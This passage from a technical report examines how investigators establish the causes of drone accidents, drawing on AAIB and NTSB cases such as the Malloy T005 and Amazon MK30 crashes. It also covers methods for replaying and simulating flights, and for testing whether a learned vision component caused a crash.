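The AAIB made 15 recommendations about the operator, airworthiness standards and the regulator, even without establishing the cause. The operator's safety case claimed that the aircraft had passed an airworthiness assessment by the Australian authority, but the authority told the AAIB that it had made no specific assessment. The UK regulator had approved the flights without meeting the operator or inspecting the aircraft. The day before the accident, a second aircraft had lost power and landed hard. The operator did not report this, and moved that aircraft's control box into the one that crashed.

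### A software update and two parked aeroplanes

Investigators had much better data on the Malloy T005 accident. On 2 April 2024, a team at White Waltham Airfield was testing an update that let the 4.5 kg drone visually track and follow objects. When the pilot selected automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left. It did not respond to the first command to terminate the flight. A command from a backup controller terminated it, but the drone came down on two parked, empty aeroplanes.

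The logs survived but had no usable GPS track. They recorded a sharp rise in throttle as the drone rolled left. The termination system activated about 10 seconds later, and the drone hit an aeroplane about one second after that. The team had believed the backup command failed too, so without the logs investigators might have looked for a fault that did not exist.

The operator did most of the technical work, and the AAIB (2025) relied on its findings. Engineers had tested the new software in a simulation based on a different drone, which had less power for its weight and responded more slowly to the throttle. On the real T005, the software commanded too much throttle and corrected too slowly. It also allowed the drone to bank to 60 degrees, twice the limit on the company's larger model. The termination command failed because the software did not respond to that command from the main controller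 in automatic mode. None of the company's other drones had this limitation, and the pilot did not know about it.

The AAIB does not state whether the visual tracking used a learned component. Either way, the accident is not evidence against the tracker, because the fault was in the throttle control. An investigator who began with the newest and most opaque part of the software could easily have examined the wrong part first.

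Weaknesses in the company's procedures allowed the faulty software to fly. Its developers thought that the paperwork for the original automatic mode also covered the update, so nobody formally reviewed the change. Nobody was responsible for overseeing test flights. The pilot at first wanted to abort because poor satellite reception had disabled the geofence, but changed his mind after hearing that an earlier flight had succeeded without one. The team was also under pressure to meet an urgent requirement. Of the operator's 13 safety actions, four changed the aircraft and nine concerned people and procedures, including one that placed simulators under the same change control as the product.

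### When there is too little left to test

A Velos V3, a 25 kg twin-motor rotorcraft, fell to the ground in Wales on 17 March 2025, and a fire destroyed it. It was on its first flight with a new transponder, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's position to other aircraft. Before the fall, the ground control unit had shown errors and unexpected changes of flight mode, and several control channels had received false values at the same time.

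The manufacturer found in tests that when the radio modem loses its connection, every channel keeps its last value. In the accident the values had changed, and differently across channels, so a simple loss of connection could not explain it, which left interference as the remaining explanation. The transponder was the likely source, since it had a nominal power of 250 watts and the aircraft had flown without such trouble before. But the AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) could not identify the source definitively, because the burnt aircraft could not be tested. Its account involves no learned component.

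The operator had also missed a chance to find the problem before takeoff. Tests that day had revealed faults in the control links. The team replaced an antenna mounting, removed the SIM cards from the backup link, moved the transponder and switched off some nearby network equipment. The faults seemed to go away, but after so many changes nobody could tell which one had helped or whether the cause was still there.

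Even intact wreckage may not be enough to establish the cause of an accident. On 11 December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing drone flew through its geofence over Salisbury Plain, and its ground operator deliberately brought it down. The operator's company recovered the wreckage and traced the problem to a new visual navigation module, but couldn't determine whether the hardware or the software was at fault. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) relied on the accident form submitted by the pilot. The module might have used a learned component, but the AAIB does not specify whether it did.

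The company did find a design weakness that it could correct without knowing the original fault. The module that failed also handled switching to alternatives such as GPS, so its failure disabled the fallback too. The company has since moved the switching logic to the flight control system. Makers of learned components should check for the same arrangement, because a monitor that runs inside the component it monitors can fail with it.

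### Amazon's MK30 in Oregon and Arizona

Amazon's MK30 drone takes off, flies and lands without a pilot steering it. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s shut down their propellers in the air within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based partly on NTSB documents, reports that false readings from lidar (a laser sensor that measures height) had caused the software to register that the drones had landed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

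What disturbed the sensors is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the update had made them more susceptible to rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that the previous model had two mechanical switches that confirmed touchdown, and that two of its three sensors had to agree before it registered a landing. Amazon had removed the switches. The company called it irresponsible to suggest that they would have prevented the crashes, and said that it now combines several sensor inputs.

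The probable cause does not mention a learned component, but the OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction". The entry's summary is AI-generated. Anyone counting accidents caused by machine learning should check the investigators' wording.

A less publicised crash at the same site is the closest real match to the invented accident. On 21 February 2025, testers placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended and hit the cart. The aircraft came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle", followed by a loss of control.

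That finding describes the accident but hardly explains it. The perception software may have missed the cart, in which case it would need improvement. Or it may have detected the cart while the planning software treated the drone above as the greater danger, in which case the planning priorities would need to change. FLYING describes an onboard perception system that looks for a clear landing spot. Such a system could well contain a learned component, but the NTSB does not discuss one. Its investigator did not travel to the site, and the published account relies on what the operator reported, including that there was no mechanical failure. One of the formal findings is "Aircraft control - Pilot", which is odd because the aircraft began the descent by itself.

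Two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Arizona on 1 October 2025, at about 9:49 and 9:58 a.m. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent website's copy of the factual report on the second crash, gives the timeline. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at 6:58 and found no obstructions. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday. The second drone left for its delivery at 9:56, about seven minutes after the first hit the crane. The report does not explain why flights were continuing.

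Investigators downloaded the later drone's flight data, but the heights are hard to reconcile. The planned height was about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The data shows the drone dropping from about 200 feet to 60 in four seconds before contact ended just east of the crane. It may have started to descend before the collision or fallen because of it. The factual report gives no probable cause and does not mention a learned component or whether either drone's sensors detected the crane. The NTSB classed both events as incidents despite the substantial damage, probably because the drones were flying under an FAA exemption rather than an airworthiness certificate.

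### Who holds the evidence

Questions remain unanswered in these cases for two different reasons. The Airspeeder never recorded its radio signal, so no investigator could have recovered it. A better recorder would solve that problem. Amazon may well have kept the MK30's perception data from February 2025, but the published findings contain none. That case needs an investigator who asks for the data and can interpret it.

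A working recorder can still omit data that investigators need. After a Tekever AR3 dived into the ground in Wales in March 2025, its manufacturer concluded that the most probable cause was a failed servo, a small motor that moves a control surface. According to the AAIB, the drone had recorded the commands sent to its servos but not the positions they reached. A network's output is likewise only a command or a judgement, and investigators also need to know what the aircraft did with it.

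Operators lead many of these investigations because they know the aircraft best. The T005 inquiry suggests this can work well, since the operator published faults in its own simulation, training and management. It works less well when the operator's account is the only one. The Airspeeder's operator told the regulator that its crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the aircraft was above the crowd. The pilot told the AAIB that they had tried the switch and it had failed, and the operator could not say who had written the account given to the regulator. AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon completed an internal review soon after the collisions in Arizona and said it was confident that neither the drones nor their technology was at fault.

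An authority that wants to investigate independently may still need the manufacturer's help. In August 2022, a DJI Mavic 3 flew out of control through a third-floor window in Bergen, Norway, and slightly injured a person inside. The investigators suspected a fault in the switch between two flight modes but could not confirm it, partly because, according to SKYbrary, the manufacturer did not provide adequate and timely help.

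Learned components will probably increase this dependence. An outside laboratory can X-ray a circuit board without the manufacturer's permission, but it can't rerun a network without the weights and the software around them, or search training data it doesn't have. An authority could settle access to these before any accident by making it a condition of approval. US law removes one reason for a company to withhold information, because nobody can use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But the NTSB's separate factual reports may be admissible, so a company's lawyers may still be cautious about sharing raw data.

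### Algorithm or management?

Some safety specialists would say that explaining the algorithm is the wrong priority, because investigators can spend months studying a neural network and overlook the managers who released it without enough testing. "The AI failed" also sounds like a complete explanation, and it is convenient for a company because it leaves out the decisions people made.

The real cases give this argument considerable support. The T005 flew with faulty software because nobody had reviewed the change. The Arizona crane stood for about two hours without Amazon's scans detecting it. The AAIB (2025) found that a Phoenix Wings Orca lost power in flight because of an ordinary software bug combined with a handling error. A second pilot's hand controller had been left in the "disarm" position at takeoff, and the motors stopped when the drone came within the controller's range. Dent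 discusses the T005 accident in *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13*, a bulletin from a confidential reporting scheme, and reports an advisory board's view that commercial pressure is inevitable in a fast-growing industry and that company directors have to understand why safety comes first.

El Safany and Bromfield reviewed 60 accident reports for *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (2025) and found that errors in design and manufacturing were the leading cause of loss of control, at 34%. This supports looking beyond the pilot for causes, but it isn't evidence for blaming management rather than the algorithm, because a badly trained network is also a design error. The figure depends on how thorough the original investigations were, and some published reports on drone accidents give very little detail.

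However, organisational findings are vague without a technical cause, since almost any company could improve its change management. Malloy's engineers knew to put their simulators under change control because they had found that the simulated throttle responded too slowly. Focusing on management can also hide a fault in the algorithm. After the Arizona collisions, Amazon promised to change its procedures to allow for moving obstacles. More frequent scans would make such collisions less likely, but would not explain why two drones of a type designed to react to obstacles flew into the same boom nine minutes apart.

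The Airspeeder accident is the strongest counterexample to this reply, since the AAIB exposed serious management failures without finding the technical cause. But that aircraft had poorly soldered circuits, untested radio settings and a safety case containing false statements, so any competent inspector would have found something to correct. A careful manufacturer's mistake is more likely to be a single decision about data, thresholds or tests, and an investigator may not recognise it as a mistake until somebody explains the network's error.

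For the invented drone, that means continuing after the technical explanation. If the network missed the obstacle because of low contrast, the investigator should find out whether the manufacturer's tests had revealed this weakness, who accepted it, and why the drone had no rangefinder. Remote pilots may have stopped similar descents before, and their reports may never have reached the designers. If a manager knew about the weakness and released the drone anyway, retraining the network would correct this error but not stop the company from releasing the next version despite a known weakness.

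## Reproducing the event by replay and simulation

The AAIB did not determine why the Velos V3 fell in Wales, partly because nobody could run the burnt aircraft again to reproduce the fault. A timeline of the invented accident might show a shadow crossing the pad, five high scores, a gust and a collision, but not whether the shadow or the gust contributed to the collision. An investigator who can reproduce the failure in a simulator can remove the shadow, keep everything else the same and see whether the drone still descends.

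Open-loop replay feeds recorded inputs to the software without letting its outputs change its later inputs. It can show whether the pad network gives the recorded frames the same scores again, but not what would have happened if the drone had stayed at 30 metres, because the later frames were recorded during the descent. Finding that out requires closed-loop simulation, in which the software runs in a simulated world that responds to its outputs. Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, explain that in flight control, sensor readings combine the effects of the surroundings with those of the drone's own motors, so the recorded readings no longer fit the flight once an engineer changes the software.

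### From the recording to a repeatable failure

The investigator starts by restoring the exact software that flew, including the weights file whose hash matches the log, the image-processing code and all the settings. Even a similar version may behave differently. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) tested three versions of a drone landing system in 150 simulated scenarios. The first version collided in 71% of them, the second in 49% and the third in 3%. An investigator who replayed a crash of the first version on the third would probably see a safe landing.

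The investigator then runs the open-loop replay and compares each new score with the logged one. Starting with an uneventful part of the recording helps, because the differences there show how accurate the replay is. Matching scores do not explain the error, but they show that the laboratory has the network that made it and can start altering the frames.

The investigator then rebuilds the scene in simulation from the recorded frames, measurements at the site, the position of the sun and the weight of the parcel. Before flying the simulated drone, the investigator should place its camera at a recorded position and check that the network gives the simulated image of the pad about the same score as the real one. If the simulated drone then descends onto the obstacle, the investigator can vary one condition at a time, such as the obstacle's brightness or the wind.

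Each version of the scene needs many runs, because simulators often give different results from identical settings. If the drone hits the obstacle in one run out of 20, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Suppose the investigator then brightens the obstacle and sees no collisions in the next 20 runs. This is weak evidence that brightening helped, because 20 clean runs would still occur 36% of the time if the rate had stayed at 5%. The investigator needs about 60 runs, for the same reason that the pilot trials used 60 obstructed pads.

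Simplifying the scene can make the failure more repeatable. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted a method that removes parts of a test, keeping each removal if the failure still occurs, until removing any remaining part would lose the failure. The original method relies on a single run at each step, but they repeated the runs and compared the failures statistically. On a lift system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had added irrelevant variation. The study did not include a drone, but an investigator could use the same method to remove neighbouring buildings, wind and the outbound flight from the simulation.

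### When the fifth score comes back as 0.949

In the invented accident, the log gives the fifth score as 0.951, but the replay gives 0.949, so the replayed drone never descends. This difference does not show that the log is wrong or that the network was not to blame.

A small difference can come from rounding. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different machines produce exactly the same result. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation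 of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single graphics processor will typically repeat its own result, but two designs may use different routines for the same calculation. Getting 0.949 a hundred times in the laboratory therefore shows only that the laboratory's computer repeats its own result.

But 0.002 is large for a rounding difference. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 and changed only the software library that did the arithmetic. All 1,000 outputs changed, though none of the predicted labels did. On average, the old and new outputs agreed in the first 15 of 23 binary digits, with a range from 3 to 20. Two scores near 0.95 that agree in 15 binary digits differ by at most about 0.000015. The scores in the invented accident, 0.951 and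 0.949, agree in only six binary digits, and the gap between them is about 130 times as large. Rounding order could still be the cause, but the investigator should look for a bigger difference in the set-up first.

Numerical precision may explain the discrepancy. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which compares one model's results across kinds of chip, lists default precisions of 24 binary digits on an ordinary processor, 11 on graphics processors and 8 on Google's AI chips. With eight binary digits, a number near 0.95 has to be a multiple of 1/256. The multiple nearest to 0.951 is 243/256, or about 0.949, so rounding the final score to this precision would be enough to produce the discrepancy. Other possible causes are a compressed copy of the frame, a different routine for resizing it, or the wrong weights. The investigator should also check which arithmetic library ran, because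 when Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular library, the software used another without reporting an error.

The investigator should treat the logged 0.951 as the best evidence of what happened, since the drone did descend, and the replay as a measurement with its own error. Replaying 1,000 ordinary frames would show the size of that error. If all the replayed scores are within 0.0001 of the logged ones, something is wrong with the fifth frame or with how the laboratory handled it. If gaps of 0.002 are common, the replay is too inaccurate to show which side of 0.95 the score fell on. Rerunning the frames on the drone's own computer, or on the same model from another drone, would remove most of the possible differences between the replay and the flight. If no such processor is available, it may be possible to imitate one. *Hawkeye* (2026) sets out to reproduce a graphics processor's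 arithmetic digit for digit on an ordinary processor.

Investigators should also decide what counts as a match before they run the replay, because if they choose after seeing the result, they will be tempted to pick a standard that the replay meets. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* uses three levels: identical outputs, the same top-ranked result, and the same success. For the pad drone, the equivalents would be identical scores, scores on the same side of 0.95, and the same flight.

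The investigator can continue working while the discrepancy is unexplained. They can set the fifth score to 0.951 by hand, let the simulated drone descend and study the rest of the event, provided the accident report states that the descent was imposed. They can also add random errors of the measured size to all the scores and count how many runs end in a descent.

The network was wrong despite the discrepancy, because an obstructed pad should score far below 0.95, and 0.949 is almost as bad as 0.951. Rounding may have determined whether the drone began to descend after that frame, but if it had kept hovering, it could have collected five high scores a moment later. This can't be checked from the recording, which has no further frames from the hover. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would prevent this sequence from starting a descent, but the network would still miss the obstacle.

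A manufacturer can avoid much of this trouble by running the network in 8-bit whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. In this form, the small classifier gave identical outputs on four Raspberry Pi boards and with both libraries. Two larger networks, each tested on 500 pictures, also gave identical outputs on two of the boards. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra warn that some instructions on Intel-type processors cut off large intermediate sums, so a laptop's outputs might still differ from the drone's.

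### Other ways a replay can diverge

| Source | Effect on the reproduction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sensor data | The laboratory has to guess an input | Find gaps from frame numbers, try several plausible values and report whether the result changes |
| Clock error | The software pairs a picture with the wrong height or command | Align the clocks on events that both recorded |
| Thread timing | Messages reach the software in a different order | Replay them in the logged order, or repeat the run many times |
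| Processor arithmetic | Scores shift slightly | Use the same processor and library |
| Random seeds | A planner chooses a different route | Restore the logged seed, or run many seeds |
| Simulated images | The network scores an artificial pad differently | Compare real and simulated frames from the same position |
| Wind | The simulated drone drifts differently | Estimate the wind's force from the flight data |

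Missing data can be the worst problem for replay. Choi and colleagues found that 85.6% of log events were missing from one real drone flight with detailed logging switched on, because the processor was slow. Flight software prioritises steering over writing to the memory card, so the busiest moments may be the worst recorded. Kim, Kim and colleagues point out in *From Control Model to Program* that current logs record high-level states and events but not the execution of the control program. Even with a complete log, a replay may therefore match the drone's movements while running different code.

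Clocks that start out of step can also drift during the flight. If the camera's clock is 0.30 seconds ahead when the motors start and 0.42 seconds ahead at impact, a single correction will be wrong for most of the flight. The investigator can estimate the offset in between by assuming steady drift. At a vertical speed of 2 metres per second, the change of 0.12 seconds is 24 centimetres of height. Simulators have a related problem if they run slower than real time while the drone's software uses a normal clock. The simulator in *AgiPIX* (2026) avoids this by supplying its own time to the drone's software.

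Thread timing matters because flight software runs several tasks at once. Suppose the pad drone's counter reads the latest score every tenth of a second. If the network finishes late, the counter might read one high score twice and start the descent after only four frames. A replay that processed the frames one by one would never show this fault. Valle and colleagues list varying computing times, message delays, physics calculations and the order of events among the reasons that identical simulations diverge. They cite research on driving simulators in which up to 74% of the tests in some configurations were flaky, meaning identical runs gave different results.

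Restoring a random seed makes the software draw the same random numbers, but calculations that use them may still give different results on different processors. If the seed is lost, the investigator can run the simulation with many seeds and report how often the failure occurs, though this will not show which route the planner chose during the actual event.

Few small drones measure the wind directly. Choi and colleagues worked out its effect by comparing the drone's measured motion with the motion a mathematical model predicted from its motor commands:

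disturbance ≈ measured rate of change − predicted rate of change

If the model predicts a forward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and the sensors measure 0.1 m/s², something has pushed the drone back by 0.4 m/s². The replay applies that push to the simulated drone at the same moment in the flight. In one example, a delivery drone crashed when it turned sharply in a strong gust, days after somebody had raised one control setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The replayed drone crashed only when the wind was included. With the wind included, reversing an unrelated change did not prevent the crash but restoring the old setting did, so the crash required both the gust and the new setting.

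Across the drones and ground vehicles that Choi and colleagues tested, the replay's average position error was under 0.73 metres. That figure overstates the simulator's accuracy, because the replay regularly moves the simulated vehicle back to its recorded position. A better test is whether the simulator correctly predicts what happens when something about the flight is changed. Choi and colleagues flew a square route during which three settings changed, then flew it again with some of the changes left out, five times for each combination. They report that the simulated flights stayed close to the real ones.

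Replay is better suited to reproducing the effect of a gust than that of an obstacle. *ROCAS* (2024), a study of self-driving cars, argues that replay works for drones because they mainly react to disturbances, whereas a car plans ahead around other road users. A delivery drone that chooses a landing place from camera images is more like the car in this respect. An obstacle affects the drone through the camera images its network processes, so replaying a recorded physical disturbance cannot reproduce the obstacle's effect.

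### Rebuilding a flight from its path

If the surroundings are unknown, software can search for a scene that would make the simulated drone fly the recorded path. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) describes Surrealist, a tool that does this with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and the Gazebo simulator. In the real flight, a quadcopter climbed to 3 metres, flew around a cargo container to a point about 20 metres away and landed.

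Surrealist begins with a small box near the route. It moves, resizes or rotates the box, simulates the flight five times, averages the paths and keeps the change if it brings the average closer to the real path. It makes its changes twice as large after a run of improvements and half as large when neither direction helps.

The tool measures closeness by dynamic time warping (DTW), which pairs the points of two paths in order and adds up the distances between them:

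DTW[i, j] = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{DTW[i−1, j], DTW[i, j−1], DTW[i−1, j−1]}

Here d(sᵢ, tⱼ) is the distance between point *i* of one path and point *j* of the other. One point can pair with several, so heights of 0, 1, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 have a DTW of zero even though the second drone started later. This makes DTW useful for comparing routes, but it can hide a delay that an investigator would want to know about. Khatiri and colleagues also report the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between paired points when the pairing is chosen to make that gap as small as possible.

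| Average of 10 searches | First starting box | Second starting box |
|---|---|---|
| DTW before the search | 383.5 | 116.1 |
| DTW after the search | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Fréchet distance before | 6.87 m | 2.25 m |
| Fréchet distance after | 1.14 m | 1.05 m |

These results are about as good as the simulator allowed. When Khatiri and colleagues compared simulations with identical settings, the DTW between them averaged 58.5 and ranged from 15.9 to 121.3. An investigator should measure this background variation before preferring one reconstruction to another, since a DTW of 59 is no real improvement on 63. The evidence also comes from only one real flight around one large obstacle. The remaining gap of about a metre hardly matters when the obstacle is a cargo container, but with a bicycle it could make the difference between a hit and a miss.

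### Searching nearby conditions for failures

Surrealist can also change a scene to make it more dangerous. Khatiri and colleagues started from a simulated flight, not the real one, and added a second obstacle. The tool moved this obstacle to bring the drone as close as possible to a collision, simulating each position 10 times. They ran the search 10 times, and every search found a position where the drone sometimes crashed. At the most dangerous position each search found, on average 25% of the runs ended in a crash and 84% came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Moving the obstacles slightly closer together made the flight safe again, because the drone then always went around the outside. An investigator who tests only a few widely spaced positions could miss such a narrow range of dangerous ones.

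Later work with PX4 confirmed that these borderline cases are unstable. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated about 5,000 flights and describe tests that pass in some runs and fail in others. They also looked for erratic steering commands before the drone got into danger. Depending on the data set, 11% to 36% of unsafe states had no clear sign of erratic steering beforehand, so a smooth path in the log is not evidence that the software was controlling the drone safely.

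Surrealist's successors have concentrated on finding failures rather than rebuilding real events. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, adapted Surrealist for a four-legged inspection robot. One experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of the missions in the generated tests, and another completed 71.2% of the same missions. The robot's manufacturer then used the tool for six months. The researchers left replicating real-world runs for future work.

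The newest successor saves simulation time by predicting results first. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network on 2,716 simulated PX4 flights to estimate how close the drone would come to two obstacles. Of those flights, 265 (about 10%) came within 1.5 metres. When they used the network to choose which scenes to simulate, 375 of 900 flights (42%) did. They ran 60 of the chosen tests three times each under the rules of a 2025 competition, and 58 were dangerous on average. Surrealist's entries in that competition produced 15 such tests over the same three missions.

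The predictions were still rough. Their typical error was between 0.71 and 1.46 metres on the three missions, and on two of them it was nearly as large as the 1.5-metre limit. This is acceptable for choosing what to simulate, but an investigator could not use the predictions in place of simulations. The network was trained on a single straight flight, and its predictions were worse on missions that crossed the obstacle area more than once.

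These failure rates come from deliberately difficult scenes, so the 42% measures how good the search is, not how often the drone would fail in service. The drone studies also tested a conventional obstacle-avoidance program. For the pad drone, a search would have to vary colours, shadows and textures as well as positions, and each simulated picture would have to affect the network as a real one does.

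### How closely simulated drones match real ones

*E2E-Fly* (2026) attributes the gap between simulated and real drones mainly to differences in flight dynamics, delays and sensor noise. Developers often train a network with randomly varied physics so that it tolerates these differences, but this does not make the simulator more accurate. An investigator needs system identification, which means measuring the real drone's characteristics and putting them into the simulation.

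In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) flew a small research drone along the same paths in reality and in four simulators, including their own, and calculated the typical distance between the real and simulated positions.

| Path | Crazyflow | Other simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in 9 seconds | 18 mm | 47 to 104 mm |
| Circle in 3.5 seconds | 60 mm | 122 to 226 mm |
| Figure of eight in 10 seconds | 11 mm | 19 to 67 mm |
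| Figure of eight in 5.5 seconds | 21 mm | 40 to 102 mm |

The gap grew with speed in every simulator. One of the other three simulators ran the drone's actual control software, but it has no result for the fast circle because its simulated drone crashed in more than half of the attempts. Running the real software therefore does not guarantee a realistic flight.

An error of only 60 millimetres can affect a network's output. If the pad drone's camera covers a strip of ground 32 metres wide from its hovering height, each of the 640 pixels across the frame represents 50 millimetres. The error would then shift the picture by about one pixel, which might be enough to move a score across 0.95.

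Measurements of camera-guided flight are scarcer. *FalconWing* (2025) reports 10 real landing attempts by a light indoor aeroplane, which were repeated in simulation from the same starting states. The average landing deviation was 0.41 metres in reality and 0.37 metres in simulation. The researchers attributed the difference to the flight model and small differences in image quality. The similar averages are encouraging, but they don't show that each simulated landing matched its real counterpart, which matters to an investigator trying to reproduce a single landing.

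Failures found in simulation do not always recur on the real aircraft. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a search that found seven types of failure in a drone's changes of flight mode. The researchers tried six of them on a real hexacopter, and four recurred. They concluded that one of the other two probably did not recur because simulation differed from flight. The developers had found only one of the seven in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. A simulated failure is therefore a good reason to test the real aircraft, but it does not prove that the aircraft would fail the same way.

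### When the simulated drone crashes too

Even if the simulated pad drone descends onto the obstacle along the recorded path, that match does not identify the cause, because a missed obstacle, one that arrived late and a faulty counter would all lead to the same straight descent. Surrealist's searches ended with different obstacle layouts that produced almost identical paths, and Shrinah and colleagues found that varied obstacles did not necessarily produce varied flights.

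The investigator therefore has to compare more than the path. A late-arriving obstacle would be absent from the first five frames, and a faulty counter would send its command without five high scores. If the scores, commands and timing also match, fewer explanations remain. The investigator may still not know why the network gave those scores, and finding out means looking inside the model.

How often the crash recurs also matters. If a low-contrast obstacle leads to a collision in 60 of 100 runs and a gust does so in one of 100, the collision is about 60 times as likely under the first explanation, before considering how common such obstacles and gusts are. A single crash in many runs shows little more than that an explanation is possible in the simulator.

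A long search weakens the evidence further. If an investigator tries 200 scenes, and each has a 1% chance of a crash unrelated to the real cause, there is an 87% chance of at least one such crash. The accident report should therefore give the number of scenes and runs the investigator tried, including those in which the drone landed safely. The investigator should also test any scene the search picked out with a fresh set of runs, because the runs that led to its selection tend to exaggerate how often the drone crashes.

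## Finding whether the learned component caused the crash, and correcting it

To prove that the pad network caused the crash, the investigator has to show that the network was active, that its output was wrong, and that a correct output would have prevented the crash. A simulated crash can match the log in path, scores and timing without proving that the network was the cause.

The log usually shows whether the network's scores affected the flight. If the counter received five high scores and then sent the descend command, the scores started the descent. If the remote pilot had already taken over and was landing by hand, the network may still have been scoring frames, but the scores had no effect.

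The investigator needs a standard for judging whether the output was wrong. If a customer put a bicycle on the pad after the fifth frame, the pad was clear when the network scored it, and the scores were right. If water on the lens hid the bicycle, the scores were wrong about the pad, but no network could have done better with those pictures. The investigator can mix the recorded frames with frames of clear pads and show them to people who know nothing about the accident. If most of these people spot the bicycle, the pictures contained enough information for a correct score.

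Investigators cannot observe whether a correct output would have prevented the crash, because that flight never happened. If a motor failed just after the descend command, the drone might have fallen onto the pad whatever the scores were. Conversely, a low score would have kept the drone away from the bicycle that arrived late, even though the network had made no error.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns software for heavy autonomous vehicles, looks for causes using only the recording of the incident, while *ROCAS* re-runs the scenario repeatedly with changes to the software and the physical conditions. A recording can help engineers find likely faults without rebuilding the scene, and it may be enough to show that a component was active and wrong. Showing what a correct output would have led to requires a re-run or a very strong physical argument. *From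 Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* also cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often spread across several components even when the repair changed a single file. An investigator who stops at the first component with a wrong output may therefore miss the one that needs repair.

### Telling four faults apart

Suppose the investigator of the invented accident is considering four possible faults. Water on the lens may have hidden the obstacle. The network may have missed an obstacle that was clearly visible in the image. The threshold of 0.95 may have been too low for a network that normally scores clear pads at 0.99 or more. Or the network may have missed the obstacle in a wind of 9 metres per second, above its limit of 8, and the drone may not have carried out the wind monitor's command to hover.

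The investigator changes one thing at a time in closed-loop simulation and runs each version many times. The table lists the expected result for each fault.

| Change to the simulation | Water on the lens | Model error | Threshold too low | Failed fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Clean picture of the same scene | No collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |
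| Highest threshold that still accepts most clear pads | Collision | Collision | No collision | Collision |
| Drone hovers whenever a monitor trips | Collision | Collision | Collision | No collision |
| Score set to 0.05 by hand | No collision | No collision | No collision | No collision |

The last row shows the direct test of whether a correct output would have prevented the crash. It would have under all four faults, so an investigator who ran only that test would blame the network every time, even when the lens was wet. The tests in the rows above distinguish the faults from one another.

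In the threshold row, a threshold of 0.98 would have stopped the descent whatever the fault was, because all five scores in the accident were lower. A threshold of 1 would stop every descent and make the drone useless, so the investigator also has to check that the drone would still land on clear pads in the same light at 0.98. If those pads also score about 0.96, no threshold separates them from the obstructed pad, and the error is in the model.

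Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose the lens was wet and the network would have missed the obstacle even in a clean picture. Cleaning the picture would not prevent the collision, so the results would match the "Model error" column. The manufacturer might then retrain the network without fixing the lens, and the same accident could happen again in the rain. The investigator can check for this by rerunning the wet frames with the retrained network. In the "Failed fallback" column, either a correct score or a working hover would have prevented the crash, so the investigator should report both faults.

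### Tracing a crash to a model that kept learning

These runs require the model that flew, which for the invented drone is the frozen file in the manufacturer's archive. If a model learns online, its last version may exist only in the wreck. *ROCAS* also notes that existing tools for analysing drone accidents focus on the flight controller and simple influences such as gusts.

*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case. The method was developed mainly at the Georgia Institute of Technology and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August. It assumes that nobody will recover the drone, so all the evidence has to reach the ground station by radio during the flight.

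Before the flight, FIRA analyses the drone's firmware, without needing the source code, and lists the software modules and the messages they exchange. It draws these as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one module to another means that the first can influence the second. It then adds the learned component. A vision network has too many neurons to draw individually, so FIRA groups those that share an output channel, which respond to the same kind of visual pattern. It uses integrated gradients to rank the groups by their contribution to each output category. Finally, it connects the camera to the groups, and the groups to the flight-control modules.

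**During the flight.** The drone sends the most informative module messages and the updated weights of the highest-ranked neuron groups. Huang and colleagues set the interval between a module's messages as

interval = B × T / [w × (1 + ΔD)]

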